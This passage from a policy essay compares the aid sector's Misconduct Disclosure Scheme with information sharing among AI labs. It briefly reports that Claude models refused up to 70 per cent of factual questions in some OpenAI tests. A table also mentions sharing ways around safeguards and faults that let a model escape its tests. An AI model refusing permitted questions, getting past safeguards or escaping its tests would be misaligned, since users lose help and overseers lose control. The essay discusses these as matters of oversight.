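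Goldring said Oxfam had alerted its other offices so that they would not endorse the men, but this could not stop former colleagues from vouching for the director privately. Charity Times' *Oxfam scandal* reports that the Charity Commission later criticised how Oxfam had handled vetting and references before 2018.

### A standard question for past employers

The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme began in January 2019. Its members promise to ask a candidate's previous employers about sexual misconduct before hiring, and to answer when other employers ask them.

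The hiring agency sends a form called a Statement of Conduct to everyone who has employed the candidate in at least the past five years, including organisations outside the scheme. Employers use the form to report whether they found that the candidate had committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, and whether they are investigating such an allegation now. An employer can instead reply that it is unable to answer and explain why. The hiring agency then makes its own hiring decision.

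The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that employers exchange the information directly and that SCHR, which runs the scheme, never receives it, so there is no central blacklist. The UN, by contrast, keeps a central database, called ClearCheck, of current and former staff found guilty of sexual misconduct. Unlike a letter to the employers listed on a CV, a database can catch someone who leaves one off. But a mistake in a database could harm an innocent person's chances with every employer that uses it.

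The scheme might not have stopped agencies from hiring the men in the Oxfam Haiti case. Action Against Hunger would have asked Oxfam directly about the director, but Oxfam had let him resign, so its answer would have depended on whether it had recorded a finding against him. Members have since agreed to complete investigations even when the accused resigns, according to the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Advisory Panel Recommendations* (2020). Oxfam rehired another of the men as a consultant, and members still do not have to check consultants or volunteers. The former chief executive of Save the Children UK would also have passed a check, because there was no formal finding against him.

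### What the figures for 2019 to 2023 show

The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Implementation Data* gives yearly totals for all members together. The response rates below come from dividing responses by requests.

| Year | Recruitments | Requests | Responses | Response rate | Rejected hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,381 | 2,681 | 1,850 | 69% | 36 |
| 2020 | 11,014 | 7,795 | 5,817 | 75% | 39 |
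| 2021 | 18,250 | 18,995 | 16,952 | 89% | 71 |
| 2022 | 29,273 | 57,065 | 51,247 | 90% | 88 |
| 2023 | 26,166 | 50,667 | 43,651 | 86% | 151 |
| Total | 87,084 | 137,203 | 119,517 | 87% | 385 |

Over the five years, members rejected about one candidate for every 226 recruitments:

**385 ÷ 87,084 ≈ 0.4%**

The response rate is high for a voluntary scheme, particularly since many of the employers asked were not members. But 17,686 requests went unanswered, and members did not always make requests. In 2020 they made 3,219 fewer requests than recruitments. Unless they made some requests for that year's recruits in another year, they hired at least 29 per cent of them without asking any past employer. By 2022 they were making about two requests per recruitment, which is consistent with contacting several past employers for each person.

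The public cannot see which members ask. Members had agreed that SCHR would publish each organisation's figures and remove those that failed to report. The scheme's advisory panel recommended publishing only combined figures, at least for 2020, to spare organisations that had only partly introduced the checks "unhelpful criticism", but this also gave them less reason to improve.

The Misconduct Disclosure Scheme reported just over 250 member organisations when its 2023 figures were the latest. Its *Stopping perpetrators of sexual misconduct moving between organisations undetected* now reports over 380, which have made more than 220,000 checks and rejected 677 applications. The CHS Alliance, which hosts the scheme, puts rejections at 667, so one of the two totals is probably an error. Using the scheme's own figure, members have rejected 292 applications from roughly 83,000 checks since the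 end of 2023, or about 0.35 per cent of checks, compared with 0.28 per cent before.

The rejections include candidates whose past employers did not answer, and some of these candidates may have done nothing wrong, so the number of rejections is not a count of offenders. The scheme reports no upheld complaints or lawsuits between 2019 and 2023. That should reassure lawyers, but candidates who never learn why they were rejected have little chance to complain.

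MPs on the International Development Committee also worried about unfair answers. *Sexual exploitation and abuse in the aid sector next steps* (2021) warned that the sector's investigations were unreliable, and that an employer could use such schemes to retaliate against someone who had raised a legitimate concern. The scheme's reply is that human resources staff share a finding only if they have some confidence in it, and that there is much more evidence of employers rehiring abusers than of ruined careers. This reply doesn't address how to protect a whistleblower whose employer invents a charge.

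### Offenders the figures miss

A member can reject an abuser because of an answer only if someone reported the abuse, an employer investigated it, and that employer replies. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 candidates have abused someone in their last job. People reported 20 of them, employers reached a finding on half of those, and 87 per cent of employers answer the form:

**100 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.87 ≈ 9**

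The scheme would stop nine of the 100 abusers, so members would reject 0.09 per cent of candidates for abuse, although abusers made up 1 per cent. It would stop ten if every request got a reply, and 17 if employers instead reached a finding in all 20 reported cases. Better investigations would therefore help more than chasing the remaining replies, which fits the MPs' advice to put reporting and investigations first.

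The figures also omit abusers who never apply because they know about the check. If the scheme deterred many of them, rejections would fall and the scheme would look less useful. Some of those people might apply to agencies outside the scheme, which have not promised to make the check. Members could roughly estimate deterrence by recording how many candidates withdraw after learning about the form, though people withdraw for many other reasons.

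### Why the scheme spread

Over 380 organisations use the scheme, compared with about 50 that HQAI lists as certified. One obvious reason is that certification requires an expensive audit, while the scheme is free and adds a form to reference checks that most employers already make. The form comes in five languages, with legal advice for several countries, so a small charity does not have to work out data protection law alone.

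The question is also narrow. Members only have to say whether they have a finding of sexual misconduct on file, not agree on what makes a good aid agency. Even so, the question needed refining. In 2023 members agreed to report all formal disciplinary measures on file, to avoid arguments about which were serious enough, according to the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme's *Advisory Panel Recommendations* (2023).

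Members would be more tempted to neglect the promise to answer the question than the promise to ask it, because answering takes staff time, raises some legal worry and mostly protects other agencies, while asking protects the agency that asks.

Donors also helped. Britain's foreign ministry funds the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme, according to the scheme's *Contact us* page, and the MPs found that the government had focused much of its international safeguarding work on such schemes. In 2020 the organisers stopped calling members "signatories" because the word might sound legally binding. In the document explaining the change, they noted that the promise could still become binding if donors wrote it into funding agreements.

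### AI labs testing one another's models

When Trump announced the White House accord, he told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord has them meet regularly to update their safety standards, but nothing in its known terms lets one company inspect another. SCHR's chief executives had reports from outsiders who had visited each organisation, whereas the AI executives will have only what each company chooses to tell the others.

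OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a peer review in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks, than its own Claude models did. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes.

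Both companies therefore published unflattering findings about a named rival, which SCHR's members never did. But all the models were already public, so the tests could not have delayed their release. The arrangement was also fragile. Wired reported at the start of August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

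A more demanding version would test models before release and send the results to each company's external auditor. The companies could also test in a circle, with Google testing OpenAI's models, OpenAI testing Anthropic's and Anthropic testing Google's, so that no two companies would test each other. Companies would still have a motive to exaggerate their rivals' faults, but the auditor could check for this by repeating some of the tests.

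### What AI companies could tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious place to share warnings. In March 2025 it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. The agreement did not include Nvidia or xAI, which have since signed the accord.

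Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs that Chinese competitors were copying their models. Each company benefits from these warnings, much as an aid agency benefits from asking about a new recruit, but it has less incentive to tell rivals about its own failures.

The nearest AI equivalent of an aid worker who is dismissed for misconduct and hired by another agency is a banned customer. If one company closes someone's account for trying to write malware, that person can open an account with another company the same day. A company could not ask its rivals about millions of ordinary users, but it could ask about organisations applying for models with fewer safeguards. It would ask whether a rival had closed the applicant's account for serious misuse or was currently investigating it, and then make its own decision. A person should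 review each ban before it counts as a finding of misuse, because automatic filters can wrongly flag a security researcher as an attacker.

Other information could take a similar form:

| Information | A narrow question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ways around safeguards | Does this method work on your models? | A leak would help attackers |
| Attempts to steal model weights | Have you seen this method of intrusion? | The answer may reveal a company's defences |
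| Models reaching outside systems | Has this fault let a model out of your tests? | Embarrassment and legal risk |
| Outside testing firms | Have you ended a contract with this firm over false results? | An unfair answer could ruin the firm |

A standard yes-or-no question is poorly suited to reporting the results of dangerous-capability tests, because without agreed measures two companies could both answer "no" after running very different tests. A full report would be more useful.

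The Forum should publish how many questions each company asks, how many it answers and what it does as a result. Combined totals, like those of the aid scheme, would conceal a company that doesn't answer.

### Competition law and secrecy

Competition law is a serious obstacle to sharing. In the United States, companies may not make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and executives can go to prison for the worst offences, such as price fixing. If the six companies used their meetings to agree when to release new models, they could face a lawsuit even if their motive was safety. Bloomberg reported that uncertainty over these rules was already limiting what the labs told each other about copying.

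Asking about a safety flaw carries much less risk, because companies can answer without mentioning prices or launch dates. Letting each company decide for itself what to do, as each agency does in the aid scheme, would also help. A joint blacklist would be harder to defend, since competitors would be refusing customers together.

American authorities have accepted similar exchanges before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, and a 2015 act explicitly protected such sharing. Congress let that act lapse for several weeks in 2025, so the companies can't depend on it. They could instead use the Justice Department's existing review procedure to ask whether it would object to their plan.

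The aid sector's experience gives some reason to hope that AI companies could share misconduct records. Data protection law seemed to rule out shared notices after 2011, but the scheme's organisers found a form that employers could use. AI companies face larger penalties and compete more fiercely, so their lawyers may reasonably take longer to persuade.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A company that asks whether others have seen a rare biological capability has probably revealed that one of its own models has it. The Forum could remove the name of the company asking, but it has so few members that the others might guess. The exchange should exclude training methods and the details of how a company guards its weights. The case for secrecy is much weaker for incidents that have already harmed someone outside the company, because the victim may know part of the story and other labs may have the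 same fault.

The companies are therefore likely to warn each other about attackers and copycats fairly readily, but to be slower to share their own mistakes. They are least likely to accuse a fellow signatory of breaking the accord, because they could later be accused themselves. If one company publicly reported another's breach and the others backed the report, that would be stronger peer accountability than anything in SCHR's account of its reviews.
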